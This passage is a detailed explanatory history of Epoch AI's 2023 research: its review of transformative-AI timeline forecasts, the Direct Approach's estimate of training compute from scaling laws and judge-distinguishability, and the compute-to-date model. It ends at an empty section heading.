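# Epoch AI in 2023: the Direct Approach and public trend tracking

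## January 2023: a small research group reviews the forecasts of transformative AI

Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that collects data on AI models and studies how fast AI is advancing. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered information on hundreds of machine learning models. Early in 2022 the group published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a study of how much computation had gone into more than a hundred models over the field's history. In April 2022 a founding team of seven turned the project into an organization, with Jaime Sevilla as director. In its launch announcement, Epoch AI said it would try to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that, if widely deployed, would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, the researcher whose forecast takes up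 much of this section, described it in economic terms in an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as growth about ten times faster.

Epoch bet that one driver of AI progress, training compute, could be measured. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. For a language model, it grows with the model's size and with the number of tokens it is trained on (tokens are units of text, each about three quarters of an English word). Unlike "better ideas" and "better data", training compute has a standard unit, and it has grown by many factors of ten. AI also improves because researchers find methods that reach a given performance with less training compute, which Epoch calls algorithmic progress. Nearly everything Epoch published in 2023 deals with both quantities.

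### Staff, money and a sponsor

Epoch had 13 staff at the start of 2023. The web version of its *2022 impact report* gives this as 9 full-time equivalents, and the PDF version gives it as 11. During the year, Epoch hired David Owen as a senior researcher, Robi Rahman as a data scientist, and several data contractors. Its *2023 Impact Report* describes a plan to add two to four more people, bringing the total to 14 to 16 full-time equivalents.

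About 99% of the money Epoch received in large donations in 2023 came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which had already given $1.96 million in June 2022. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from it of $188,558 in February 2023 and $6,922,565 in April. The first supported Epoch's investigations of broad questions about AI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations*. Open Philanthropy described the second only as "general support". The researcher Carl Shulman gave $100,000 in March. In February Epoch had been seeking $6.07 million over two years, so the April grant alone covered the request and allowed Epoch to plan its spending through September 2025. Epoch named finding other funders as a goal for 2024.

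Epoch was not yet legally independent. Its fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research charity with 58 permanent staff at the end of 2022. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that accepts donations for a project without its own charitable status and is responsible for how the project spends them. It usually runs the project's payroll and contracts as well. Rethink Priorities (2022) described its Special Projects team as a way to let sponsored groups concentrate on their core work. The arrangement lasted until early 2025, when Epoch became an independent nonprofit with its own board (Epoch AI, *2025 impact report*, 2026).

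### Cotra's biological anchors

In January 2023 Epoch AI published a literature review by Keith Wynroe, David Atkinson and Jaime Sevilla. It put ten forecasts of transformative AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at any intellectual task), into one format. The format gives the probability that such AI arrives by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the years in which that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Five of the forecasts are model-based, meaning they come from an explicit calculation. The other five are judgment-based, meaning they reflect what a person or group believes, all things considered.

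The review also sorted the models by the kind of evidence they use. Inside-view models are based on the details of AI development, such as trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms. Outside-view models mostly leave out those details and use how often comparable things have happened before.

Of the inside-view models, Epoch's staff trusted Ajeya Cotra's most. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft written at Open Philanthropy, Cotra asked in which year a developer could afford the computation to train a transformative model. The answer depends on how many FLOP the training would take with the methods of 2020, and on when anyone could pay for that many.

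The first is the hard one, because nobody had trained such a model. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. Since that phrase has several reasonable readings, she kept six and gave each a probability. Anson Ho, one of Epoch's founders, laid them out in Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”*, from which these figures come:

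| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor is far too low. For scale, training PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

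The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain does from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons, assuming that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. The neural network anchors, which get most of the weight, assume a model that runs at the brain's processing speed and has as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as such networks usually have, then estimate how much training data a model of that size needs.

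The amount of training data a model needs depends on what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. That may be about a second when the model is guessing the next word, but it could be months when it is running a research project. The short horizon covers one second to about 17 minutes, the medium one runs up to about 12 days, and the long one up to about 32 years. Cotra regarded the horizon length as the largest uncertainty in the report. The genome anchor assumes a long horizon and a model that runs at the brain's speed but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

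For the second question, Cotra extrapolated by assuming that algorithmic progress would halve the required compute every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, levelling off after a millionfold fall. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Combining the answers to the two questions gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

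The whole analogy is open to doubt, because evolution and the training of a neural network by gradient descent are very different processes. The anchors also span thirteen orders of magnitude, which suggests that the computation required is largely unknown. The Direct Approach, Epoch's own attempt to estimate it later that year, starts from language models instead of the brain. But the anchors matter less than they appear to, because when the affordable amount of computation multiplies every year, an error of one order of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by only a few years, whereas an error in the growth rate compounds.

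### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson took nearly the opposite approach in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), also written at Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had built AGI yet. He then asked what that person should believe in 2021.

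The model starts from Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for the chance of an event whose probability is unknown. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(*n* + 2). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* describes the simplest version, in which each calendar year counts as one try. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 passed without AGI and count as failures, so the chance for the next year is 1/66. The chance of sixteen more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

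Davidson thought this far too high, because the rule gives AI researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year, when *n* is zero. He therefore made the first-trial probability an input. He looked at other ambitious technologies that a serious field had set out to build, and arrived at a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. In the version he preferred, the chance after *n* failures becomes 1/(300 + *n*). The same cancelling product is then 363/379, and the probability by 2036 drops from 20% to about 4%.

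Counting tries by calendar year ignores how fast the field was growing. The central estimate rises to 8% if tries are defined by researcher-years and to 15% if they are defined by growth in compute, because a decade of rapid growth then contains many more tries. Davidson combined these versions, assigned a 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and reached about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high settings gave 1% and 18% by 2036.

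The median therefore falls after 2100. Davidson called this result a prior, a starting belief to revise with other evidence, so it is not a claim that AGI is a century away. The model does not account for the fact that language models had begun to write working code.

### The other eight

The first group has three more models. The insights-based model starts from a guess about what share of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made. It then extends the rate of discovery since 1945 in a straight line, counting only discoveries at least as important as the LSTM, a 1997 design for neural networks. The whole brain emulation model estimates when someone could scan a human brain and run it on a computer. This requires hardware, funding, scanning technology and neuroscience, so the estimated date is when the last of the four becomes available. *Phase transitions and AGI* builds on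 the economist Robin Hanson's work on shifts to much faster modes of economic growth, and estimates how many more times the economy will double before the next shift.

The judgment-based forecasts include a survey by the research group AI Impacts of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2021. AI Impacts contacted 4,271 people and 738 responded, a rate of 17%, so the respondents may not be representative. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, supplied a forecast from 314 people as of October 2022. Two more forecasts come from individuals. Cotra updated her own views in 2022, and Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, gave his in a series of posts.

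The fifth forecast came from Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests. Eight members met on 21 January 2023 after Epoch asked for updated numbers, and Epoch then revised its review to match. Their medians ranged from 2034 to 2060. A few months earlier, the team had put the chance of AGI within twenty years at 32%. The members attributed their shorter timelines to spending more time with current systems and to thinking through progress year by year, relying less on outside-view formulas. Some still gave Davidson's approach real weight. Their track record consists mostly of questions that resolve within a year, so it is weak evidence of how accurate their forecasts for 2050 are.

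| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Median year | Staff weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| **All models** | **27%** | **2089** | |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
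| Cotra's 2022 update | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| **All judgments** | **57%** | **2045** | |

### How the two averages work

The weights come from eight members of Epoch's staff. For each model, they gave a probability that its assumptions and method were essentially right, and for each judgment, a probability that the forecaster was well calibrated on this question. Epoch scaled each person's answers to add up to one, then averaged them across the eight people.

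They then combined the two groups by different rules. For the models they took a plain weighted average of the probabilities. If each model is one possible set of true assumptions, then the overall chance is the chance that a set holds times the chance of AI given that set, added up over all five. For the judgments they used the geometric mean of odds, which many forecasters prefer for pooling people who have each already weighed the evidence. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). One raises each forecaster's odds to the power of the weight, multiplies the results, and converts back. For 2050, in the order AI Impacts, Metaculus, Samotsvety, Cotra, Karnofsky:

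$$0.667^{0.08} \times 1.703^{0.23} \times 1.5^{0.40} \times 1.5^{0.17} \times 0.786^{0.12} \approx 1.34$$

Odds of 1.34 are a probability of 1.34/2.34, or 57%, exactly the published figure.

The match is less close for the models, where a weighted average of the rounded 2050 figures comes to about 29%, against the published 27%. The difference probably arises because the published figure averages gamma distributions, smooth curves often used for waiting times, that were fitted to each forecast. A fitted curve need not pass through every point in the table. The weights also contain a small error, since the eight individual weights for biological anchors average 0.52, not 0.50, which would widen the gap a little.

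Two percentage points is a small difference compared with the spread among the staff. One person gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and another gave them 0.14. The five models imply about a 41% chance by 2050 with the first person's weights and about 16% with the second's. Epoch AI cautioned that the aggregate depends on the weights and "even more so" on the averaging rule. In the rounded table for 2050, however, the weights matter more, since switching the models to the geometric mean of odds only lowers 29% to 24%. The rule may well matter more in later centuries, where the outside-view curves have very long tails. The judgment group gives 57% for 2050 under either rule.

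The median is 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgment-based forecasts, mostly because the two groups give different weight to outside views. Half the weight among the models is on forecasts that put the chance of transformative AI by 2050 at 25% or less, while no judgment-based forecast puts it below 40%. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla guessed that most of the forecasters were reasoning from recent progress in machine learning, which seems right given what Samotsvety wrote about its own change of mind.

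The ten forecasts also represent fewer than ten independent opinions. Cotra appears in both groups, and her 2022 update reuses her model with new inputs. Karnofsky drew on several of the models, and one Samotsvety member's figures (44% by 2050, 67% by 2100, a median of 2060) are the same as his. The two most trusted models, which received 78% of the weight, both came from Epoch's main funder. Davidson had advised Epoch since its launch, and he and Cotra later joined its board. These ties don't show that the staff favored their funder's work, and there were few other explicit models to choose from, but the staff were not disinterested judges.

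The authors acknowledged two further weaknesses. First, the forecasts concern different events. Davidson's AGI can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Samotsvety's has to pass for human before judges who are trying to unmask it, in competition with a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who can consult experts. The brain emulation model isn't about machine learning. Second, many of the numbers are interpolations from the gamma curves. The authors fitted Karnofsky's curve only to his figures for 2060 and 2100, and warned that it would miss important parts of his view. It clearly missed his estimate for 2036. He had written that the chance by then was "more than 10%", but the curve gives 24% by 2030.

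### The medians seen from 2026

Scott Alexander reviewed Biological anchors in a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He found most of its premises sound but its date about twenty years too late, and traced the error mainly to algorithmic progress. Cotra had said she spent the least time on this component. Her main source was a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and she had assumed a slower rate because narrow benchmarks are easy to optimize for. Alexander relied on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, which used Epoch's later data and put the gain from better methods at about threefold a year, where Cotra had assumed about 1.3-fold. Combined progress from hardware, spending and methods was 10.7-fold a year, against a forecast of 3.6-fold. Crox put the newer figures into a successor model that Davidson had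 published in 2023 and got an estimate of 2030 for AGI.

Cotra had expected the model to err in the opposite direction, by overstating the chance of an early arrival, because regulation or some other bottleneck might get in the way. Marius Hobbhahn, one of Epoch's founders, had guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. He had also objected that the model treated such rates as fixed numbers when they should have been distributions. That objection holds up well, because a wider spread on the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have put more probability on the 2020s and 2030s.

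The judgment median of 2045 is still close to some current forecasts. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that such AI arrives this century, and the bar is arguably higher than Samotsvety's. The panel's dates may also be too late. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most.

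The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives much earlier dates for a narrower milestone: the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported slightly shorter timelines again. Kokotajlo was also forecasting in 2023. Epoch's review names him but leaves out his forecast because he had not explained it in enough detail.

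## February to April 2023: how the Direct Approach estimates the computing power needed

Cotra had estimated the computation needed for transformative AI from the human brain. In February 2023, Epoch researchers Barnett and Besiroglu tried to estimate it from the behavior of language models instead. Their paper, *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), describes a way to use a language model's average prediction error to estimate how long its writing could pass for an expert's, and then how much training compute is needed. (An autoregressive model produces a sequence piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it, as language models do with text.) They called the method the Direct Approach because it doesn't rely on a biological proxy.

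### Imitation as proof of competence

The Direct Approach assumes that if a skilled judge can't tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model is at least about as good as the expert, because the judge could use any shortfall to tell them apart. Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 relies on the same idea. The converse doesn't hold, since a Go program can be easy to recognize because it plays far better than any person.

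No model will imitate people perfectly, so Barnett and Besiroglu measure how good an imitation is by its k-performance, the average number of samples a judge must see to tell the model reliably from a human expert. For text, a sample is a token. For chess, it could be a move. Suppose a judge needs 250 moves on average to tell a program from a grandmaster, and the judge is also a grandmaster. The vast majority of games are shorter than that, so one game usually isn't enough to tell them apart, and the program presumably plays at about grandmaster level or above. The compute used to train it is then an upper bound on what a grandmaster-level program requires. This inference is a little coarse because small differences in strength take many games to show, so a slightly weaker player would also pass.

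### What the loss measures

Developers train a language model to lower its loss, the average error in predicting the next token. The unit here is the nat, a measure of information based on natural logarithms. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

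$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. This formula is a scaling law, usually named after Chinchilla, the model the group built to test its findings. The last two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model and its data grow, but *E* remains however large the model becomes.

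Information theory splits the same loss in another way:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{KL}(p \parallel q)$$

Here *p* stands for the true probabilities of human text and *q* for the model's. The first term is the entropy of human text, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor, which can't know which of several good words a writer will choose. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra error from inaccuracies in the model's probabilities. It is zero only if they match the true ones exactly. Barnett and Besiroglu equate *E* with the entropy and the reducible loss with the divergence, and the rest of the method depends on this.

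Barnett had made a simpler forecast in 2021 by extending the trend in language models' error until it met an estimate of human-level error. As he explained in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a forum post that accompanied the report, he had used the entropy of text, *E*, as the target, but under the scaling law a model needs infinite compute to reach it. The question then was how close to *E* a model's error needed to be.

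### How many tokens a judge needs

The Direct Approach uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1945. In this test, an ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities exactly and starts out undecided. For each token, the judge divides its probability if a person wrote the text by its probability if the model did, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. A token twice as likely from a person as from the model adds ln 2, about 0.69. For 90% confidence, the judge stops when the total reaches ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, in either direction.

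Single tokens often point the wrong way. On average, though, the total drifts toward the truth by exactly the divergence per token, so the expected reading length is roughly

$$K \approx \frac{\ln\left(\gamma/(1-\gamma)\right)}{L - E}$$

where *γ* is the required confidence. If the reducible loss halves, the judge needs twice as many tokens. The full formula in the report also allows for the judge sometimes stopping at the wrong answer, which lowers the top of the fraction from 2.2 to about 1.76 at 90% confidence.

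The loss measures the average evidence per token when the text is human, but a judge reading the model's own text gathers evidence at the rate of the reverse divergence, *D*(*q* ∥ *p*), which the loss does not measure. The two rates are nearly equal when the distributions are very close, but they can differ greatly if the model occasionally writes something no person would.

Wald's test also assumes independent samples, but each word in a text depends on the earlier ones. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat language as a stationary ergodic process, meaning that its statistics don't drift and can all be learned from one long enough sample. By a standard theorem, the average evidence per token then converges to the divergence, so the formula still applies. They concede that real language doesn't meet this condition.

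Human judges need more tokens than an ideal judge, which the report models with a slowdown factor. It assumes that each piece of evidence moves a person's log-odds by only a fraction of what it should. If that fraction is one fiftieth, the slowdown factor is 50 and the person needs 50 times as many tokens. The average number of tokens is the same if people instead notice only one fiftieth of the evidence. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* draws this factor from a distribution informed by a poll of Epoch staff, with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. Epoch described the factor as perhaps the most subjective input.

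### The length of a scientific paper

The approach also requires choosing how long the imitation has to last. Epoch AI chose scientific research as the task whose automation would most plausibly be transformative, and treated a scientific paper as its product. Barnett defended this shortcut by arguing that a high-quality paper, free of fraud and statistical trickery, presumably results from research that was done properly. The average paper in 2014 was 8.4 pages long, which is 5,600 tokens at 500 words per page and three quarters of a word per token. Epoch AI used this length as an anchor, and a poll of its staff produced an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000, nearly four times the length of the average paper.

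One reader of Barnett's post doubted that the length of the finished paper is the right one to use, because an equation describing reality may be very short, but finding it can require keeping a great deal in mind at once. If so, the threshold should be longer.

### An illustration with numbers

This illustrative calculation uses the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues and Epoch's median slowdown factor of 53.1. Training compute is about 6*ND*. With 10^25 FLOP, roughly the largest training run when the report came out, the best split under the formula is a model of 117 billion parameters (*N*) trained on 14 trillion tokens of text (*D*). The two shrinking terms are then 0.070 and 0.085, which add up to a reducible loss of 0.155 nats per token. An ideal judge needs 1.76/0.155 to 2.2/0.155 tokens, or 11 to 14. Multiplying by the slowdown factor gives 600 to 750 tokens for a person, about a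 page.

When compute is split optimally between model size and training data, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −*αβ*/(*α*+*β*), which is −0.154. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the number of tokens needed to distinguish the model's output from human text by about 1.4.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss (nats per token) | Ideal judge (tokens) | Human judge (tokens) |
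|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.155 | 11–14 | 600–750 |
| 10^28 | 0.054 | 33–41 | 1,700–2,200 |
| 10^31 | 0.019 | 94–118 | 5,000–6,300 |
| 10^35 | 0.0045 | 390–490 | 21,000–26,000 |

A single paper takes roughly 10^31 FLOP, and Epoch's median threshold of 21,000 tokens takes roughly 10^35. The relationship between compute and k-performance is a straight line only on a chart with logarithmic axes, though the report calls it linear.

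Because the curve is so flat, the estimate is very sensitive to the other inputs. Doubling the slowdown factor cuts the required compute by a factor of about 90. Moving that factor alone from the 15th to the 85th percentile of Epoch's poll changes the requirement by nearly ten orders of magnitude. With the scaling law held fixed, the slowdown and threshold distributions together imply an 80% range from about 10^26 to 10^44 FLOP. Epoch's web page misprints *A* as 306 instead of the original 406.4, but using the wrong value would make the requirement only about 2.3 times lower.

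Barnett's own range was narrower, with a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP using 2022 algorithms. He thought 10^40 was a reasonable hard upper bound. He arrived at these figures partly by considering how long a text Chinchilla could reason through coherently. He wrote that someone who thinks it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post should choose a slowdown factor of at least 10 but below 50.

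Barnett and Besiroglu had criticized the biological anchors for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude. With inputs from Epoch's poll, the middle 80% of their own estimate spans about 18, so the new method was hardly more precise when it appeared. Its advantage was that experiments could measure some of its inputs.

### Why the bound is soft

The result is an upper bound because training a model to copy people is only one way to get the work done, and another way may need less computing power. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* (2024), an explanation by a group that studies AI scenarios, adds that AI might transform society by a route other than science. The bound is soft because it holds only for a given set of inputs, and a longer threshold or a failure of the scaling law would raise it.

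Epoch AI judged that the bound exceeds the true requirement by no more than a few orders of magnitude, as long as deep-learning models that predict sequences remain the dominant kind of AI. In July 2023 it adjusted its calculation to reflect this, multiplying the bound's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths. This lowers a requirement of 10^35 FLOP to about 10^32 FLOP.

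The raw distribution also has a problem at the low end, since it gives some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing transformative AI. Epoch corrected for this by modeling the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely with larger training runs, and updating on the runs that had failed to produce it. Cutting off everything below 10^25 would have left an odd jump in probability at that line, with amounts just above it unchanged.

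### Is *E* the entropy of human text?

A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* objected that *E* is only the loss that one architecture, trained in one way on one dataset, would approach in the limit. Barnett agreed but did not consider the point devastating. He replied that a broad enough class of models should converge on the true entropy, but conceded that these models probably would not, because of constraints such as the limited amount of text they can take in at once.

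For a human judge to need 5,600 tokens, the total divergence has to fall to about 0.02 nats per token. If the architecture's lowest achievable loss is further than that above the entropy of human text, no amount of compute will get a model to the threshold. Nobody knows *E* to that accuracy. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the original charts and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a fit to a different collection of web text, which implies a value of about 1.87. Part of that difference will reflect the text itself, because there is no single *E* for human writing.

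### The reach of the scaling law

In April, the forecaster Nuño Sempere reviewed the report in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). He noted that the formula has four free parameters, possibly five counting *E*, and recalled the old joke that four are enough to fit an elephant. He had no strong view on whether the law was overfitted, and he accepted a forecast conditional on the law continuing to hold.

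The formula has only five parameters, fitted to 400 training runs, so overfitting is less of a worry than how far the formula is extrapolated. The models in the fit had up to about 16 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens, so none of the runs can have used much more than 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and 10^31 is eight orders of magnitude more. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on the original data and found that it describes the runs it was fitted to well, but that its predictions for larger runs get worse the further they are from those runs.

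Epoch allowed for error in the constants by giving *α* and *β* a standard deviation of 0.05 each. Lowering both by one standard deviation while leaving *A* and *B* unchanged raises the requirement for one paper from about 10^31 to about 10^37 FLOP. This wide allowance probably overstates the uncertainty, because in a real fit *A* and *B* would shift to compensate.

### Web pages in place of science

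The scaling law describes models trained mostly on web pages and books, while the threshold concerns scientific papers. Loss varies with the kind of text. Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla's loss at 0.34 bits per byte on computer code, 0.63 on papers from a preprint server and 1.03 on chat logs. When they repeated part of their analysis on code and on another web collection, they again found that model size and data should grow about equally. This gives some reassurance about how to divide compute between the two, but it does not show how fast the reducible loss falls for scientific writing. Barnett acknowledged that he had no such data and would have liked some. Another commenter suggested that developers might already have used most of the world's papers, so that further training on other text would lower the overall loss without making a model better at science.

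Others doubted that text is enough, because science also involves observing the world and running experiments to answer questions that reading can't settle. Barnett agreed with this too. He said his target was reliable human-level reasoning over long stretches of text, and that it was questionable to assume transformative AI would soon follow.

A related complaint was that a model could match the typical paper by rehashing what is known, whereas important papers go beyond all earlier ones. Barnett answered that GPT-3.5 already wrote poems that were not in its training data. Another answer is that a judge could eventually distinguish a model that never discovered anything from human scientists, but only after reading a great many papers, because most human papers contain no breakthrough either. If one paper in a hundred contains a breakthrough, the threshold should be nearer 560,000 tokens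 than 5,600, and the required compute rises by a factor of about 10^13.

### Judges who make mistakes

Sempere found the slowdown factor irritating, because a judge who knew about the slowdown could correct for it and update faster. He suspected that people also misread evidence, taking a sign of a machine for a sign of a person. The model can account for part of this. A judge who misreads 49% of the evidence at random still moves toward the truth at one fiftieth of the ideal speed, which on average is the same as a slowdown factor of 50. But this judge's running total also fluctuates much more, so the judge will often reach the wrong verdict with full confidence.

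He also questioned the assumption that a judge stops just past the required confidence. If a model's output is nearly perfect apart from a rare and obvious giveaway, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures, the judge's confidence jumps from doubt to certainty. He expected this to cause little error. It may matter more than he thought, because rare giveaways make the reverse divergence large while hardly affecting the loss. A model could then seem much closer to human when measured by its loss than when someone reads its work.

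He was less sure about ergodicity. He wrote that texts containing new discoveries might violate the assumption, and he wished the authors had discussed when it fails. One of Barnett's commenters went further, arguing that much of what people write depends on events outside the text, which a model has no access to, so assuming ergodicity probably makes transformative AI look closer than it is.

Sempere nonetheless called the approach elegant and recommended publication. Barnett was more critical. He thought the method might prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, and added, "in fact, I consider this the most likely outcome". He hoped only that it would be a better foundation than the existing models, which he thought were probably even worse. One of his reasons was that a model's loss may be a poor guide to what it can do, so forecasters might have to use benchmarks instead. Epoch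 later tried this, and *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* reports that average scores across many tasks follow compute fairly smoothly, while scores on individual tasks are harder to predict.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a way to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would read a text written by either people or a model, pressing a key to reveal each word, and stop once they were 90% sure which had written it. They would get plenty of practice and earn rewards for speed and for being right about as often as they claimed. The slowdown factor is the number of tokens they needed divided by the number an ideal judge would need. Repeating the test with different kinds of text would show whether the factor is constant, as the method assumes.

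No results from this experiment appear to have been published by December 2026, and the median of 53 is still a guess. Even if the experiment measured the factor to within a factor of two in either direction, the compute estimate would still span nearly four orders of magnitude, not counting uncertainty about the threshold.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time

Since 2024 the leading developers have increasingly followed training on text with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct results, and have let models reason at length before they answer. Both practices make the Direct Approach's bound less informative. They don't contradict it, because if enough training on text alone would suffice, it still would. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at a job but less like a human writer, so k-performance may stay flat or fall as ability rises.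 Reasoning at run time improves results with computation that doesn't count as training compute, so the training requirement depends on how much a user will spend on each answer. Barnett cautioned that a more efficient method could leave the bound far above the true requirement, and this caveat covers both cases.

There is some evidence that the Direct Approach's estimate lies far above the computing power actually needed. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a forum post, combines Epoch's estimates of training compute with measurements of the length of task, in human working time, that models complete in half of attempts. That length grew about fivefold for each tenfold increase in compute, while the scaling law implies 1.4-fold growth in k-performance, the length of a convincing imitation in tokens. Working time and tokens are different quantities, and the newer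 models also had better algorithms, so compute alone doesn't explain the fivefold growth. Still, useful ability has grown much faster with compute than the scaling law implies for k-performance.

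## May 2023 onwards: turning the compute estimate into a date

The Direct Approach gives an amount of compute. To get a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how much compute developers will have in each future year. In May 2023 Epoch AI combined the two estimates in an interactive model on its website, where visitors could enter their own inputs and see the forecast change.

### From dollars to effective FLOP

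The model runs many simulations. Each one draws a requirement *T* from the Direct Approach's distribution, along with growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms, and then steps forward a year at a time until

$$A_t \times I_t \times F_t > T$$

Here *I* is the cost in dollars of the largest training run in year *t*, *F* is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and *A* is the gain from algorithmic progress. Multiplying *I* by *F* gives physical FLOP, the operations the chips perform. Multiplying that by *A* gives effective FLOP, the operations the same result would have taken with 2023 methods. Transformative AI arrives in a simulation once effective FLOP exceed the requirement, and its probability by a given year is the share of simulations in which it has arrived by then.

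Epoch starts by assuming that the largest training run in 2023 cost $61 million, a figure it derived from a tentative guess at what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4. At 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that buys 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Chip speeds then follow an earlier Epoch projection, with a further gain of up to 250-fold as designers tailor chips to AI. Faster progress also shortens a chip's useful life, which offsets part of the gain. Epoch assumes chips last three years if speeds rise by 30% a year and twelve if they stop rising.

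Epoch based its rate of algorithmic progress on a study of image-recognition models by two of its researchers, which estimated 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold. Methods for language models might improve faster or slower, so Epoch multiplies the 0.4 by a factor from a staff poll. This factor has a median of about 0.66 in the published specification, which would reduce the yearly gain from 2.5-fold to about 1.8-fold. Epoch also caps the total gain from algorithms, at a median of about five orders of magnitude.

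Because spending on one training run can't outgrow the world economy forever, Epoch capped it at a share of world output, with an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46%. In 2023 that was about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion, with a median of about $165 billion. The model sets spending at *l*(1 − e^(−*v*/*l*)), where *v* is what developers would spend without a cap and *l* is the cap. This is almost equal to *v* when *v* is small relative to *l*, and levels off at *l* as *v* grows.

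Epoch adjusts the requirement before making the comparison, using the update on past training runs and the five-sevenths scaling. In the update, the yearly chance of arrival grows with compute to the power 0.3, so a run ten times larger doubles it. Epoch entered eight years of runs at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. The two years at 10^23 therefore count half as much as the year at 10^25, and the eight years at 10^17 count only about 3% as much.

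### How the median moved from 2036 to 2029

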